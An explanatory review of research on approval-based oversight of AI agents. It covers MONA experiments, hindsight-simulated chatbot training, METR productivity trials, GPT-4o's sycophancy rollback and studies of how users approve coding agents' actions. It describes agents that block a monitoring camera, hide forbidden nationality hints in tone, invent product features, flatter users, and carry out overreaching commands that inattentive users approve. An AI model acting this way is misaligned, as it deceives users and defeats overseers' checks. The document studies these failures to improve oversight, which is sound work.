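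The monitor's approval had surprisingly little effect in this task. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinarily trained agent still passed the information on covertly. The MONA agent avoided this because its training did not reward its summaries for the decisions that followed.

### Blocking the camera

The third experiment used a grid of 16 squares with two boxes and a hole. The agent was supposed to push one box into the hole. It earned 1 point for each box it pushed in and lost 0.01 for each move, and a camera ended the session as soon as it detected a box going in. An agent could get a second point by first blocking the camera with a box and then pushing both boxes into the hole.

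In this experiment, the approval did account for future steps. A program worked out the best way to do the job honestly and used this to calculate the exact value of every position. A one-step agent given this approval pushed in a single box and stopped. Agents that optimized over longer horizons were more likely to block the camera, even with the same perfect approval.

Farquhar and colleagues also started one set of agents from a policy that always blocked the camera. MONA training removed this behavior about as quickly as it taught the task to an untrained agent. So MONA can remove a hack an agent has already learned as well as steer it away from hacks it hasn't found yet, at least in a grid this small.

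A fourth experiment was inconclusive because ordinary training produced no lasting hack for MONA to prevent. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried various ways of colluding, but then went back to bidding up to their limits, just as they did under MONA. Farquhar and colleagues blame the training set-up, which was more complicated than in the other tasks. Still, the result shows that ordinary training doesn't always produce the hack researchers expect, and MONA's benefit depends on how often it does.

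None of these experiments involved a person judging long-run effects. In the coding and loan tasks, a language model applied a narrow rule to the first of only two steps. In the grid, the overseer was a calculation that couldn't be wrong. TAMER's trainers were people, but they taught simple games in which mistakes soon became obvious. A test of human foresight would need people to rate actions whose harm appears much later, in a task where the agent could benefit from their mistakes.

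### Adding noise to the overseer's foresight

Farquhar and colleagues did test imperfect foresight in the camera grid. They added random errors, drawn from a bell curve centered on zero, to the calculated values and used the result as approval. As the errors grew, one-step agents did the job less reliably, and agents needed a longer optimization horizon to do it well. But even with large errors, some horizons were long enough for the agent to succeed and short enough to keep it from blocking the camera.

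One-step agents are sensitive to noise here because good and bad moves often differ very little in value. Each move carries a penalty of 0.01, so a position one move closer to finishing is worth 0.01 more than the present one, and a position one move further away is worth 0.01 less. If the approval for each position has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1, a step backwards will get a higher rating than a step forwards about 44% of the time.

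A longer horizon helps because it includes the real reward for pushing in a box, so the agent depends less on approval to find it. Blocking the camera first takes more moves than just pushing in a box, so some horizons are long enough for the honest solution but too short for the hack. When the researchers changed the grid so that blocking the camera took two or three boxes, they could lengthen the horizon further without causing hacking. In a real task nobody would know how many moves the shortest hack took, so Farquhar and colleagues advise a cautious guess.

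The noise was also tolerable because random errors are no more likely to favour blocking the camera than any other arrangement of boxes. But if overseers shared an error, such as consistently mistaking a blocked camera for a tidy room, even a one-step agent would have a reason to block the camera. Farquhar and colleagues didn't test such errors in this experiment.

The success with heavy noise also depended on letting the agent do some of the looking ahead, so it is weak evidence for a purely approval-directed design. Agents given no approval also needed a longer horizon to do the job. But they blocked the camera less than agents given very noisy approval, so bad forecasts from an overseer can be worse for safety than none.

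### Replacing the perfect overseer with a learned one

Heath replaced the exact approval in the camera grid with two simple statistical models that learned from examples. One estimated the probability that an action belonged to the intended behaviour, and the other the probability that it belonged to the hack. The approval was the difference between the two. The table compares the best run with earlier results.

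| Training | Steps of practice | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the job as intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | about 1,000,000 | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, perfect approval | about 1,000,000 | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned approval | 1,536 | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that Farquhar and colleagues released, so they confirm what the original runs found but aren't an independent repetition. The last row is new. Heath's agent never hacked, but it also usually failed to do the job.

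It is too early to conclude that a learned overseer is safe but useless, because the agents had little practice. A session in the grid lasts up to 50 moves, so 1,536 steps amount to about 31 full-length sessions, while a million steps amount to at least 20,000 sessions. Heath's longest runs had only 3,072 steps. An agent with so little practice might also fail under a perfect overseer.

The absence of hacking is just as hard to interpret. The hack requires blocking the camera and pushing in two boxes, so an agent that usually can't push in one has little chance of managing it. Heath acknowledges this, and adds that the learned approval may have been too weak a signal to teach any coherent behaviour. Most settings were run only once, so luck may also have affected the results.

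Heath's overseer also had an advantage, because one of its two models had learned from examples of the hack. An overseer would have no such examples in the cases MONA is meant for, where it can't recognize the hack.

Two more runs would help separate the effects of practice and oversight. One would give an agent perfect approval but only 1,536 steps. If it also did the job about 12% of the time, the learned overseer would not be the cause of the low success rate. The other would give an agent the learned approval and a million steps, which would be enough practice to find the hack if the overseer's errors rewarded it.

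## Ratings given before and after the consequences are seen

MONA's overseers have to rate an action without seeing its result. Liang and colleagues instead recommend showing raters what an action led to, or probably would have led to, before asking for a rating. Each team has an experiment that supports its advice.

### How a chatbot can inflate its own rating

A customer who rates a sales chatbot before their new television arrives knows little about the television except what the chatbot said. Training on such ratings rewards the chatbot for raising expectations, which it can do by giving good advice or by exaggerating.

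Liang and colleagues define the foresight value of a conversation as the benefit the customer expects from it, based on the probabilities they believe in when it ends. The hindsight value is the expected benefit calculated by a simulator that hasn't seen the conversation.

For example, suppose a television is worth 1 to the customer if it has 8K resolution and −1 if it doesn't. A customer who thinks the chance is 50% values the purchase at 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. If the chatbot's claims raise the customer's estimate to 95%, the value becomes 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. A simulator that estimates the chance at 10%, based on the product's specifications, gives a value of 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 whatever the chatbot said.

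In a training method called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), a customer talks to a chatbot and makes a decision, a simulator generates the outcome, and a rater then judges the chatbot on both the conversation and the outcome. Language models can fill all three roles, so no real customer has to make a bad purchase to produce the training data.

The simulator may be wrong, but Liang and colleagues argue that the chatbot has no incentive to distort the simulator's predictions, because they don't depend on what the chatbot says. This is true as long as training doesn't change the simulator. But the chatbot can still exploit the simulator's existing errors. If the simulator wrongly expects one brand of laptop to last ten years, a chatbot that steers customers to that brand will get high ratings. The optimizer's curse then applies to the simulator's errors instead of the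 rater's.

### Training on simulated customers

Liang and colleagues trained two small language models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, as chatbots. A larger model, Llama 3.1, played the other parts. In the shopping task, each customer needed one particular feature and could buy one of three products or nothing. The chatbot had a list of every product's price and eight features, some of them unspecified. The customer could learn the features only by asking.

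A customer who bought nothing got a true utility of 0, and one who bought a product without the required feature got −1. For a suitable product, the utility was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the customer paid, so the highest possible utility was 1. The table gives the averages for Llama 2.

| How the chatbot was trained | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
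| On immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| With hindsight from the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| With hindsight from the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Only unsuitable purchases score below zero, so an average of −0.71 means at least 71% of customers bought something without the feature they needed. On average, customers would have been better off buying nothing, yet their satisfaction was almost as high as possible.

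In one conversation, a chatbot trained on immediate ratings told a customer that a $1,010 television had 8K resolution, although the list didn't specify its resolution. A chatbot trained with hindsight recommended a $1,438 model that had 8K resolution.

The results in the table come from a training method that repeatedly generates new responses and scores them with a reward model. Training on immediate ratings did less harm with another method, which learns from a fixed set of comparisons, and led to a utility of −0.51. This fits the optimizer's curse, since a chatbot that tries more responses has more chances to find ones that raters overrate.

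When the chatbots recommended restaurants and online courses, training on immediate ratings again raised satisfaction and lowered true utility, while training with hindsight raised true utility. Some of the honesty also carried over to other subjects. On a set of tests for made-up information, Llama 3 averaged 44% before training, 43% after training on immediate shopping ratings, and 50% after training with hindsight.

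### Two hundred human shoppers

Simulated customers might be easier to fool than real ones. To check this, Liang and colleagues had 30 people judge each of ten pairs of shops. The simulated rater agreed with the majority every time. Ten pairs are too few to show how often it would agree in general, since a rater that agreed 80% of the time would still match the majority on all ten about one time in ten.

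In the main study, 200 people shopped with one of two Llama 3 chatbots, choosing questions from a menu and reading prepared answers. They rated the chatbot after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether their product had the required feature, rated the chatbot again, and chose whether to keep the product or return it.

| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
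|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret (returning the product) | 64% | 23% |

A developer who compared the chatbots by their first ratings would have had no reason to choose the better one. Liang and colleagues found that customers who gave the hindsight-trained chatbot higher first ratings also tended to get higher true utility, but they found no significant relationship for the other chatbot.

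People's foresight was therefore useful when the chatbot was fairly honest but nearly useless otherwise. The forecasters in Tetlock's tournaments and Bernard's trials didn't have to rely on an adviser trained to win their approval. An overseer who learns about an action mainly from the agent proposing it could do considerably worse than they did.

### What a single purchase leaves untested

The customers in these experiments were wrong about present facts, such as whether a television had 8K resolution, and the simulator needed only the product list to determine them. Predicting whether the television will break down in four years is much harder, and the experiments didn't test that.

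The outcome also had only one possible cause, a single decision. If someone takes a recommended course and is unemployed two years later, the course may not be the reason. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that processes with many stages will need simulations that adapt to the situation.

They also prove that hindsight becomes more reliable as it covers a longer period. If a rater sees the true consequences for N steps after the advice, the estimated difference in value between two chatbots is wrong by at most

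γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ).

With γ at 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, this error falls below 1 point out of 100 after about 460 steps. If each step is a day, the rater needs to see about 15 months of consequences. The formula covers only what happens after the rater stops looking, so any mistakes the simulator makes during those 15 months would add to the error.

Customers also learned nothing about the products they hadn't bought. In one failure that Liang and colleagues report, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The hindsight-trained chatbot said that only a $950 model had them, although a $770 model did too. The customer got a suitable dishwasher and could be satisfied with it, but unknowingly overpaid by $180. Liang and colleagues also tried showing raters full information about every option, which would expose such errors, but in real life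 people rarely find out how the alternatives would have turned out.

### When playing out the consequences brings hacking back

A form of hindsight failed in Farquhar and colleagues' loan-review task. MONA kept nationality out of the decisions at first. When Farquhar and colleagues based each summary's approval on how a fixed model's decision scored, the agent began hinting at nationality through its tone.

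An ordinarily trained agent used the same trick, sometimes subtly. In the invented data, the correct decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. When a Welsh teacher and an English teacher both earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, the agent described the Welsh teacher's finances favourably but wrote that the English teacher's "extremely low margin" needed careful consideration.

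The trick worked on the fixed model without any code, because a gloomy summary makes almost any reader more likely to reject a loan. Farquhar and colleagues found that the ordinarily trained agent also began by exploiting this reaction, and later learned to read its own hints better than the fixed model could. They call the early version a single-step hack and the later one a multi-step hack, because the later one required the summary and the decision to work together. They also present the trick that fooled the fixed model as a multi-step hack, but by that standard it is a borderline case.

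They list six ways to form approval, from the safest to the least safe.

| Basis of the approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves | Rejects plans the overseer couldn't carry out |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | Misses benefits the overseer can't foresee |
| A stronger predictor, such as a research team, makes the forecast | May predict success without revealing that it depends on a hack |
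| The overseer finishes the task in a simulation | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| The AI finishes the task in a simulation | The agent can learn any hack that works in the simulation |
| The overseer waits for the real result | Same incentives as ordinary reinforcement learning |

RLHS is closest to the fourth method, because the customer finishes the task by choosing a product. The dishwasher case shows a mild form of the weakness listed for that method. The chatbot hid the cheaper model, which steered the customer towards a choice that would still look good afterwards.

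### Why both results can hold

A good recorded outcome meant that things had gone well in the shopping task, but not in the loan task. In the shopping task, the rater learned whether the customer had got the required feature, and seeing this corrected the raters' mistakes. In the loan task, the score rewarded agreement with decisions that depended on nationality, which the designers didn't want the agent to use, so seeing the outcome gave the agent a reason to break the rules.

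Suppose an agent manages repairs in a block of flats. It can repair a leaking pipe properly, do a cheap repair and describe it as excellent, or do a cheap repair and switch off the leak alarm. An overseer can rate the action the same day, or wait a year and rate it by the number of recorded leaks.

| Action | Rating on the day | Rating after a year | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proper repair | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
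| Cheap repair with a glowing report | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Cheap repair with the alarm off | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

An agent trained on ratings given before the consequences are seen (foresight feedback) can win approval within a single step by persuading the overseer, for example with a glowing report that the overseer believes. Training on ratings given afterwards (hindsight feedback) favours plans that shape the outcome the rater will see. For example, the agent could switch off a leak alarm so that nobody records any leaks.

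The overseer could use the lower of the two ratings, which would favour the proper repair here. But a capable agent might then try to disable the alarm in a way that seems harmless at the time, such as by scheduling maintenance on it. The hints in the loan task would also have passed this test, because the summaries looked acceptable and the decisions scored well.

Liang and colleagues argue for hindsight feedback because developers already train advice chatbots on immediate ratings, which can teach the chatbots to deceive people. They expect hindsight feedback to improve as AI systems get better at predicting outcomes, even if those systems don't share human goals. Farquhar and colleagues are more concerned with future agents whose plans people can't follow. They see flattery as a single-step problem that people can address by helping raters judge better, and they consider foresight feedback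 safer for systems far more capable than people.

The two positions are compatible for many uses. Rating in hindsight seems clearly better for a shopping assistant that answers a few questions and can't alter the product or the customer's later experience of it. For an agent that runs a company's accounts for a year and can edit the records its overseer will use to judge it, the loan result is a strong reason not to train on how the year appears to have gone.

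### Judging an effect after living through it

The shoppers could use a definite fact to correct their first impressions. People who live through the consequences of a decision often have to judge its effect themselves, without measurements. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that this judgment can be badly wrong.

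Becker and Rush work at METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do. Their team recruited 16 experienced software developers to complete 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for about five years. The tasks took two hours on average, and the team randomly chose which ones the developers could use AI tools for.

The developers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%. After the study, they estimated that it had reduced their time by 20%, but it had actually increased it by 19%. Their estimate was therefore still wrong by 39 percentage points after they had used AI, compared with 43 before.

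Yet the developers were fairly good at telling long tasks from short ones. The correlation between their forecasts and the time tasks actually took was 0.64 when they could use AI and 0.59 when they couldn't. They were wrong about the difference AI made, probably because no developer did the same task both with and without it.

Screen recordings showed that with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing instructions, waiting for the AI and checking its work. Some said the work took less effort, and they may have mistaken this for working faster.

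Outside experts didn't do better. Thirty-four economists and 54 machine learning experts predicted average reductions of 39% and 38%.

If an agent had proposed giving these developers AI tools to speed up their work, they would have approved the proposal both before and after trying the tools. Training on either rating would have taught the agent the same mistake. Raters correct a mistake in hindsight when the outcome itself reveals it, as the shoppers did, but they may not when they have to compare the outcome with what would have happened otherwise.

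The trial was small, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39% for the slowdown, and the slowdown applies to early-2025 tools and to experts working on large projects they knew well. But the developers' error about their own speed is still relevant to overseers, because the developers knew their work well and had just done it.

### What METR found later

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why the researchers don't trust the trial's results. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and people who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to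 say how long each task had taken.

The raw results from METR (2026) suggest that AI reduced task time by 18% for the original developers and 4% for the new ones, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR believes these figures probably understate the benefit, and that AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026 than it had a year earlier. An outside analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, adjusted for the missing tasks and developers using assumptions chosen to favour a large benefit, and estimated a speed-up of about 20%.

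As people come to rely on an AI agent, fewer of them will agree to work without it, which makes it harder to measure what difference the agent makes. This would also make it harder to check an overseer's judgments in hindsight.

Surveys avoid that problem but depend on the kind of judgment that failed in the first trial. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had helped them. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. When METR asked about the value of the work instead of its speed, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

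METR's staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR tentatively suggests that they knew about the earlier error and lowered their estimates. If so, evidence of past mistakes can improve hindsight. METR also examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. It could inspect public work from only two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

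Records of work with an AI coding agent don't fully solve the problem either. METR (2026) used such records to estimate time savings for seven staff members and got factors from about 1.5 to 13. The note's author considers these a soft upper bound and believes the true productivity gain was substantially lower. People can save a lot of time on tasks they wouldn't have thought worth doing without AI.

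In November 2026, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* used a design that doesn't rely on anyone's impression of the benefit. Every participant had eight hours of active work to make the same AI training program run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Participants couldn't hold back tasks, and nobody had to work without AI. But the design compares one AI model with another, so it can't show how much faster either group was than people with no AI.

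## What approval ratings have done in deployed AI systems

AI companies collect far more ratings than any experiment, because chatbots let users click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer. Many of these clicks are foresight feedback, since people often rate advice before they act on it. None of the products described here is a pure approval-directed agent, because their developers train them on a combination of users' ratings and other scores, such as those for correctness or safety.

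### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The company withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. The model also fuelled people's anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

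In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first explained that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Three days later, it added that the update had introduced a reward signal based on users' thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

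A small change in the mixture can have a large effect. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.6 with users, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If users' ratings have weight w and the main signal has the rest, the honest answer leads by

0.2(1 − w) − 0.3w = 0.2 − 0.5w.

The honest answer scores higher only if w is below 0.4. Raising w from 0.35 to 0.45 would therefore make training favour flattery, even if nobody's ratings changed. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings, because the actual weights are private, the company called its explanation an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data.

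The update did well on OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compares users given the new version with users who keep the old one, and those who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

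The A/B test was a poor way to catch this fault, because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings used to train the update. If people overrate flattery, a model trained to please them will do well on a test of whether they are pleased. First ratings had the same problem with Liang and colleagues' shopping chatbots, which scored nearly equally. A/B tests normally assign users at random, so OpenAI already had much of what it needed for a good experiment. It could have learned more by also asking users a month later how the advice had worked out.

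OpenAI noticed the problem within two days of completing the release. It changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the old version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours. This fits Christiano's expectation that people will notice and correct the failures of approval-directed designs. But the flattery was blatant, and a slight tendency to agree with users might have lasted much longer.

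OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases, to give hands-on testers more say, and to block a release over problems such as deception even if A/B tests looked good. It also planned to weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily.

### Conversations that could lead people astray

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. The paper defines people as disempowered if their beliefs are false, or if their value judgments or actions don't reflect their own values. A conversation rarely shows what someone truly values or does afterwards, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment.

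One Claude model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then graded the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential. On a test set, over 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient standard, since a model that always answered "mild" would meet it for every conversation except those the human graded severe.

The table gives the rates. The last column counts conversations with signs that the harm had occurred, including some with only moderate potential.

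| Type of influence | Severe potential | Signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgments left to the AI | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Personal decisions and actions left to the AI | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

The risk was moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software. False beliefs most often involved sycophancy. In some conversations, Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof that someone was spying on the user, and replied with words like "CONFIRMED".

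To see how users rated such conversations, Sharma and colleagues graded another 563,612 that users had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were positive. The share was higher among conversations with moderate or severe potential for each of the three types of influence. This pattern held across subjects, so it isn't just because people rate relationship advice more generously than computer code.

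The people who click these buttons may not be typical users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer to the same question. Lonely or distressed users might rate any sympathetic reply highly. The result is good evidence that users often approve of potentially harmful conversations, but weaker evidence that they like the harmful part.

### Ratings after people acted

Some users returned to the same conversation after acting on Claude's advice, and a number of them regretted sending a partner or relative messages that Claude had written. The share of positive ratings was well below average in conversations that showed signs of actual harm to a user's actions or value judgments. Anthropic describes this as a reversal of how people rate such conversations in the moment.

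The reversal is weaker evidence for hindsight than it appears, because the researchers often identified these cases by the user's regret, in remarks such as "I should have listened to my own intuition". People who write that are likely to click thumbs-down. Someone who sent a message written by Claude and was happy with the result would probably not have counted as a case of harm. The low ratings therefore don't show how often people regret acting on the advice.

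Users who had adopted false beliefs were the exception. They still gave more positive ratings than average, even though some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Like the developers in METR's first trial, they had lived through the consequences without discovering their mistake. They would probably also have expressed approval if asked about their long-term satisfaction.

Over the year to October 2025, the share of positive ratings rose from 75.7% to 83.7%. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm also rose, which a company that looked only at approval would have missed. Much of the improvement in ratings may have been real, since the models were getting better. Sharma and colleagues can't explain the rise in potential harm. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started giving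 ratings. According to Anthropic, sycophancy has been declining from one generation of models to the next.

Randomized trials give better evidence about what happens to users later. Sharma and colleagues cite two from 2025, by Kirk and colleagues and by Luettgau and colleagues, in which people talked with an AI over a sustained period. Neither trial found a clear long-term benefit to wellbeing, although Luettgau's participants readily followed the AI's personal advice. Users' willingness to act on advice may therefore be nearly as poor a measure of its value as a thumbs-up. Sharma and colleagues also cite Cheng and colleagues, who found that talking to a sycophantic model made people less willing to repair a real conflict with someone.

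### Picking the answer with the highest predicted approval

Sharma and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes closer to how Arthur chooses. They wrote 360 artificial conversations, each ending with a message that invited a disempowering answer, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each. A preference model, also called a reward model, then picked the answer it scored highest.

The share of disempowering answers hardly changed when the preference model had more answers to pick from. If it had shared the bias in users' ratings, the share should have risen, as the optimizer's curse predicts. The preference model was trained for honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may have offset the bias, though not by enough to reduce the share. The AI grader that classified the answers was also inconsistent enough to hide a modest effect.

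One example shows how debatable these classifications can be. A user with a report due has not eaten by early afternoon and asks the AI to "just decide". One answer tells the user to stop and eat. The other suggests the same but adds that the user knows their own situation best. The preference model scored the first answer 0.838 and the second −0.139. If these scores follow the usual reward-model formula, a person would prefer the first answer about 73% of the time.

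Sharma and colleagues counted the first answer as supporting disempowerment, but it is sensible advice and does what the user asked, so preferring it is hardly an error of foresight. They acknowledge that high ratings for such answers may reflect a robust desire to defer to someone else.

### Approving a coding agent's commands

Coding agents can delete files or publish private data, so many ask for permission before they act. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked by default until August 2026 on most subscriptions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and the later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97%.

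Neither figure shows how carefully people check requests. Suppose 1% of requests are harmful. One developer refuses all the harmful ones and 2% of the harmless ones, while another refuses 3% of all requests at random. Both accept about 97% of requests, but the first stops every harmful one and the second stops only 3% of them.

To measure directly whether people check permission requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Once in each session, a permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

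Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing permission requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Low stakes don't obviously explain why refusals were rarer later in the sessions. Fatigue could explain the drop, but the testers who reached 50 requests could also have been the ones who clicked quickly from the start.

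Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it proposed but only 3% of its permission requests. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, similarly found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Some of the rejected plans were probably safe but not what the user wanted, so the two rejection rates don't measure the same kind of vigilance.

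A plan in ordinary language is also easier to judge than a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that approving a short, routine-looking script authorizes whatever code it contains. Inadequate user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported cases of agents mishandling files. Users had switched on automatic approval in 80 cases, and the request was uninformative in 31, with some overlap. These reports can't show how often such accidents happen, but they complicate the advice to divide an agent's work into steps small enough to judge, because the consequences of a single command can be harder to foresee than those of a larger plan.

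People supervise AI agents differently as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic analysis of millions of interactions. New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks they stop checking each action beforehand and step in when something goes wrong. Stepping in afterward can fix a bad edit, but it can't restore a deleted database that has no backup.

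The increase in automatic approval doesn't necessarily reflect earned trust. People who had bad experiences may have quit long before their 750th session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval can come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. Knowing about the risk evidently doesn't guarantee care, though developers who give agents more freedom may see more incidents.

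People also put off decisions they could make well in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) had participants write rules for an agent before a simulated day of work. None of the actions involving private data that day were necessary for the agent's tasks, so a rule of "never" would not have blocked any necessary work. But 23 of 35 participants told the agent to ask them each time. Among participants who wrote such rules, 148 overreaching actions of all kinds went ahead, 133 of them because the user approved them when asked.

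Few of these figures link approval to what happened afterwards. Anthropic did so for real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users had mostly chosen the mode themselves, and an AI model judged the harm, so the check may not account for the whole difference.

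### From these products to Arthur

The findings about raters don't depend on how developers trained the AI, so they apply to approval-directed agents better than the findings about AI behaviour do. An agent that learned from the testers' clicks would have 910 approvals and 143 refusals of dangerous commands as data. It would correctly predict that people usually approve such commands.

Hugh would have hours to consider each action, so the testers' refusal rate is more relevant to a developer who tries to build Arthur cheaply from clicks that users have already made.

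These products are much weaker evidence of how strongly approval would shape a pure approval-directed agent, because OpenAI changed several things at once and Claude's training also draws on written principles and AI-generated examples. The GPT-4o case also doesn't test whether a short horizon makes an agent safer, because flattery games the ratings in a single step.

The acceptance rates would also mean something different for Arthur. Claude Code proposes a command mainly to get a job done, so a refusal can show that the user objects to its method. Arthur chooses actions by predicting what Hugh would approve of, so if he predicts well, Hugh will accept nearly everything he proposes, whether or not Hugh has foreseen the consequences.

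## Giving the evaluator more foresight

Arthur mostly proposes what Hugh is likely to accept, so the obvious way to improve Arthur's choices is to improve Hugh's forecasts. Hugh can learn to forecast better or rely on people and AI systems that already do. A designer can also arrange Arthur's work so that less depends on anyone's forecast.

### One bus timetable, six kinds of approval

Farquhar and colleagues' six ways to form approval differ in how safe they are and how much they let the agent achieve. Suppose an agent planning a town's 40 bus routes first proposes that all the buses meet at one interchange every half hour. If the agent then coordinates the routes well, passengers will get much better connections. But the proposal also gives the agent a way to inflate the punctuality figures. Buses will wait at the interchange for several minutes, so if the agent later records punctuality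 only there, nearly every bus will count as on time, however late it runs elsewhere.

Approval is safest when the overseer rates a proposal by predicting how they would finish the job themselves. This overseer couldn't coordinate 40 routes and would expect missed connections, so they give the proposal a low rating. That keeps the agent from learning the trick, but it also means the town doesn't get the better timetable.

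The overseer can instead predict how useful the interchange will be if the agent continues the work, without seeing what the agent does next. Judging a plan is usually easier than producing one, so the overseer can approve the interchange for its better connections. The town loses only the plans whose benefits the overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues expect this method to be right in many cases and used it in their main experiments.

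If the overseer hires transport consultants to make the forecast, the agent can also win approval for plans that only a specialist would appreciate. But the consultants may spot the trick, predict excellent punctuality figures because of it, and not tell the overseer.

The other three methods play out the consequences. If the overseer finishes the timetable in a simulator, the rating can include benefits that nobody predicted. But the agent can then earn a higher rating by drafting the timetable so that the interchange looks like the natural place to record punctuality, and the overseer may complete the trick without noticing. If the agent finishes the timetable there instead, it can use all its skill, but it can also play the trick itself. The only remaining protection is that the agent gains nothing from effects the simulator omits. For example, if the simulator doesn't model the drivers,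 the agent gains nothing from plans that depend on drivers skipping their breaks. Finally, the town can run the buses for a year and base the rating on the recorded punctuality. The agent can then learn to do anything that raises the figure, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

The more the approval depends on outcomes, the higher the agent's scores should be, though some of the increase may come from tricks. Farquhar and colleagues leave finding the best balance in a realistic setting to future work. The three safer methods rely entirely on forecasts, so they improve only if the forecasts do.

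### Training and teamwork

The best evidence that people can learn to forecast better comes from the Good Judgment Project. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone et al., 2015) analysed 743 of its volunteers, who forecast 199 world events over two years. The project had randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in teams of about 15, and had trained some of them in probabilistic reasoning. The training taught them to look for comparable past cases, average several estimates and watch for wishful thinking. It took about an hour to read, according to *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019).

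Training correlated with accuracy at 0.17, and teamwork at 0.30. If the groups were about equal in size and the scores followed bell curves, a randomly chosen trained forecaster would beat an untrained one about 60% of the time, and a team member would beat someone working alone about 67% of the time. These are useful gains for an hour's reading and a shared website. But of the 1,593 people who started, the analysis included only those who took part in both years and made at least 30 forecasts, so differences in who stayed may have affected the results.

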